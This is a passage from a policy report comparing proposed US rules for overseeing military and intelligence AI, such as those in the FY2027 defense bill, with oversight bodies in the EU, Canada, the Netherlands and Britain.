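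Section 705 is the closest provision in these bills to Deeks's notification rule. It would require the Director of National Intelligence to report any novel use of AI to the intelligence committees before an agency deploys it. This avoids Patel's objection about systems that never stop running, because the duty arises once, at the start. The agencies would still have some discretion over what is "novel". If analysts began using an old translation tool to pick suspects, that ought to count, but an agency in a hurry might say it doesn't.

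Two sections deal with lethal targeting. The Director would have to identify the AI tools that the intelligence agencies use for it, report on them to the committees and issue policies to reduce the risks. The Director would also have to require labels on AI output that informs targeting. With a label, an officer would know that a machine produced the claim that a building is a barracks, and an investigator could trace the claim later. Labels are easy to add, but they don't show whether the claim is true. The review of targeting tools is more weakly designed, because the Director, who coordinates the agencies, would be examining their work.

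Other sections call for guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and for research on whether the agencies' AI could accidentally escalate a conflict. The committee would also speed up help for whistleblowers by requiring an inspector general to give security guidance within seven days to anyone who intends to contact the intelligence committees. This could matter for AI because the people who notice a misused tool usually hold clearances, and may stay silent if they don't know how to report it lawfully.

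The House Intelligence Committee passed its own bill in a closed session on 20 July. The bill would establish a chief AI officer for the intelligence community and give the community's inspector general new powers, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). Congress had already assigned work to an officer with that title in the 2026 act, so the House provision may mainly secure the post in law. The committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, said in a House Intelligence Committee statement (2026) that the committee has "a heightened responsibility" for oversight because the agencies' work is concealed.

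### The December text

The House text of the final bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 8 December 2026. It provides for a joint explanatory statement, in which negotiators from both chambers explain their compromise. It again includes the intelligence authorization act as a division, so Congress would decide the year's rules for military and intelligence AI in a single vote.

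Several sections respond to the watchdogs' recent problems. Section 212 concerns DOT&E's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, both of which suffered under Hegseth. Section 217 concerns a repository for test data, which GAO had suggested in June.

Section 154 shows that legislators are willing to write GAO's advice into a defense bill. It deals with implementing GAO's recommendations on the F-35 fighter's technical data and contract fees. GAO has asked Congress to consider the same step for some of its older recommendations on AI.

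It is less clear how much the negotiators accepted of the Senate's framework for autonomous weapons or the intelligence committees' rules on AI. Both remain proposals until the president signs an act that contains them.

### Europe's exclusions

The European Union has the most detailed AI law of any major government, but that law also has a national security exemption. Article 2(3) of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, excludes AI sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies regardless of who does the work, so it covers an intelligence agency's contractors as well as the agency itself. Under the same article, the act does not affect member states' powers over national security.

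The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. If a military system moves to police work, even temporarily, it comes under the act. If a company sells a face-matching tool to both the police and an intelligence agency, the company has to meet the act's requirements for the product. The agency's own use stays outside the act, but the agency gets a tool whose maker had to document and test it. OMB's memorandum binds agencies, not suppliers, so it does not provide this benefit to an American agency that buys the same kind of tool for a classified system.

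The reasons for the two exemptions also differ. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so the EU had limited power to regulate it. The US government has no such limit, because both the president and Congress can make rules for the Pentagon. An American who cites the EU to defend the US exemption is therefore using an argument that depends largely on how power is divided in Europe.

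The Council of Europe, the 46-member organization responsible for the European Convention on Human Rights, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, a country need not apply the treaty to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the condition that it conducts them consistently with international law, including human rights law, and with respect for its democratic institutions. The condition adds no new duty, but it makes clear that a country's existing obligations still apply to the activities it exempts. National defense falls outside the treaty altogether.

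European countries also exempt security AI from their general rules, but like Canada, several of them have independent reviewers with a legal right to inspect the exempt agencies.

### Canada's review agency

Canada's Parliament created the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) in 2019. It can review any national security or intelligence activity in any federal department, and it has a right to see nearly all the information it asks for, including classified and legally privileged material. The main exception is confidential cabinet records. Its recommendations are not binding.

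The best Canadian example of oversight of automated analysis comes from NSIRA's predecessor, the Security Intelligence Review Committee. In its annual report for 2014–15, the committee described a data analysis center that Canada's security service had run since 2006. The Federal Court judges who approve the service's warrants had not known about it. The center analyzed data collected under those warrants, including information on people who posed no threat. In November 2016 the court ruled that the service had kept this information illegally and failed in its duty to be candid with the judges.

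The case closely resembles that of the NSA's alert list, but in Canada an outside reviewer's public report alerted the court. Parliament then passed a law that let the service keep and analyze such datasets under set conditions, as part of the same reform that created NSIRA. NSIRA later found that the way the service applied those conditions was inconsistent with the law, so ten years of work had not yet brought full compliance.

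NSIRA has also examined a case similar to the American border example. Canada's border agency sorts air passengers before they land, partly by using software to match their booking data with risk scenarios. NSIRA found that the agency did not record its methods well enough for anyone to verify that they were lawful. The agency also could not consistently justify its indicators, which created a risk of discrimination. The agency agreed to improve its records. Reviewers could establish all of this by asking what each indicator was supposed to predict and on what evidence, without examining the inner workings of a model.

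In December 2025, NSIRA was conducting a broader study, the *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025). No findings appear to be public.

### The Dutch oversight bodies

The Netherlands divides oversight of its intelligence services between two bodies. Before the services can use their most intrusive powers, such as hacking or tapping cables, a minister must approve and then a small independent commission, the TIB, must agree that the approval is lawful. Its decision is binding. A second body, the CTIVD, later reviews what the services have done and has direct access to their computer systems. Since 2018 its complaints division has also been able to issue binding orders.

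The 2017 Dutch law on the intelligence and security services bars them from acting against a person solely on the basis of automated analysis. The Biden framework had a milder rule, which required agencies to warn readers when a report relied only on AI.

In a 2022 report on software that automatically searches open sources, the CTIVD found that these tools reach far beyond an ordinary internet search because they can draw on enormous collections of personal data, including leaked files. The committee concluded that the law's general permission to consult open sources did not provide enough safeguards for such tools, but on this point it could only urge a change in the law.

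The CTIVD, which reviews the work of the Dutch intelligence services, has limited the data that automated tools can use. In 2020 it found that the services had kept huge datasets obtained by hacking beyond the legal time limit by declaring whole sets relevant. Most of the people in such data are of no interest to the services. In June 2022, after a complaint from the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the CTIVD's complaints division ordered the services to destroy five of the datasets. American inspectors general cannot order an agency to destroy data.

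The services' supporters argued that the rules were too rigid for fast-moving work against foreign hackers. A temporary law, in force since July 2024, moved some of the TIB's checks on such operations to the CTIVD, which supervises them while they run and can order the services to stop. The law also let the services keep bulk datasets for longer. Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical expert, resigned in 2022 in protest at the plan, which he thought would weaken the check before an operation starts. A government that loses before an overseer may change the overseer's rules. The FBI similarly changed its own rules when it claimed a new legal basis for getting phone records.

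### Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner

The Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 created Britain's oversight system. A minister signs a warrant for intrusive surveillance and, except in urgent cases, a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve it before it takes effect. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner leads these judges and a staff of inspectors, who visit the intelligence agencies and the police. Officials must give them the information they need. A technology panel advises the commissioner on technological changes such as AI.

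The commissioner's best-known finding concerns how MI5, the domestic security service, stored data, not how software analyzed it. In early 2019 MI5 told Adrian Fulford, then the commissioner, that it could not be sure one of its main computer systems met the legal rules on copying, access and deletion. People inside MI5 had known of the risk for some time. Fulford concluded that MI5 had handled the data unlawfully, and the judges went on approving warrants only after MI5 took steps to limit the problem. In January 2023 the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance ruled that MI5 had broken the law from late 2014 until 2019 and that the Home Secretary had approved warrants without making adequate inquiries.

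Under the British design, MI5 needed the commissioner to approve warrants every week, so it had a strong reason to cooperate once the problem was out. But inspectors with full access had failed to find the problem for years, and they learned of it from MI5 itself. The surveillance court had the same trouble with the NSA.

In 2024 the British Parliament relaxed the rules for large personal datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. One argument for the change was that the intelligence agencies needed more data to train machine learning models. Under the new rules, an agency head can authorize the use of such a dataset, but a judicial commissioner outside the agency still has to approve either the authorization or the category to which the dataset belongs.

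### Which designs have a record

| Design | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Independent reviewer with a right of access | Canada, the Netherlands and Britain have used it for years and have published findings of unlawful conduct |
| Outside approval before surveillance | In force in the Netherlands and Britain, for surveillance powers and not for AI tools as such |
| Binding order to delete data | The Dutch complaints division has used it |
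| Presidential approval with notice to Congress | An established practice for covert action, but only a proposal for AI |
| Interagency review of high-risk tools | Presidents have used it for targeted killings, and it lasts only as long as they want it |
| Notice of waivers for autonomous weapons | US law since December 2025, with no notice yet public |
| Standard assessments of Pentagon AI | US law, but the first results are not due until 2028 |
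| Advance notice of novel intelligence AI, records of target selection, incident repository | Proposals in the 2027 bills |

The three foreign bodies have mainly overseen surveillance. Their laws grew out of disputes over tapped phones and bulk data, and their greatest successes concern information that an agency should not have kept. None of them is known for reviewing software that picks targets in a war. An American reviewer modeled on them would be well prepared to examine AI that searches intercepted messages, but would have to develop a way to examine Maven almost from scratch.
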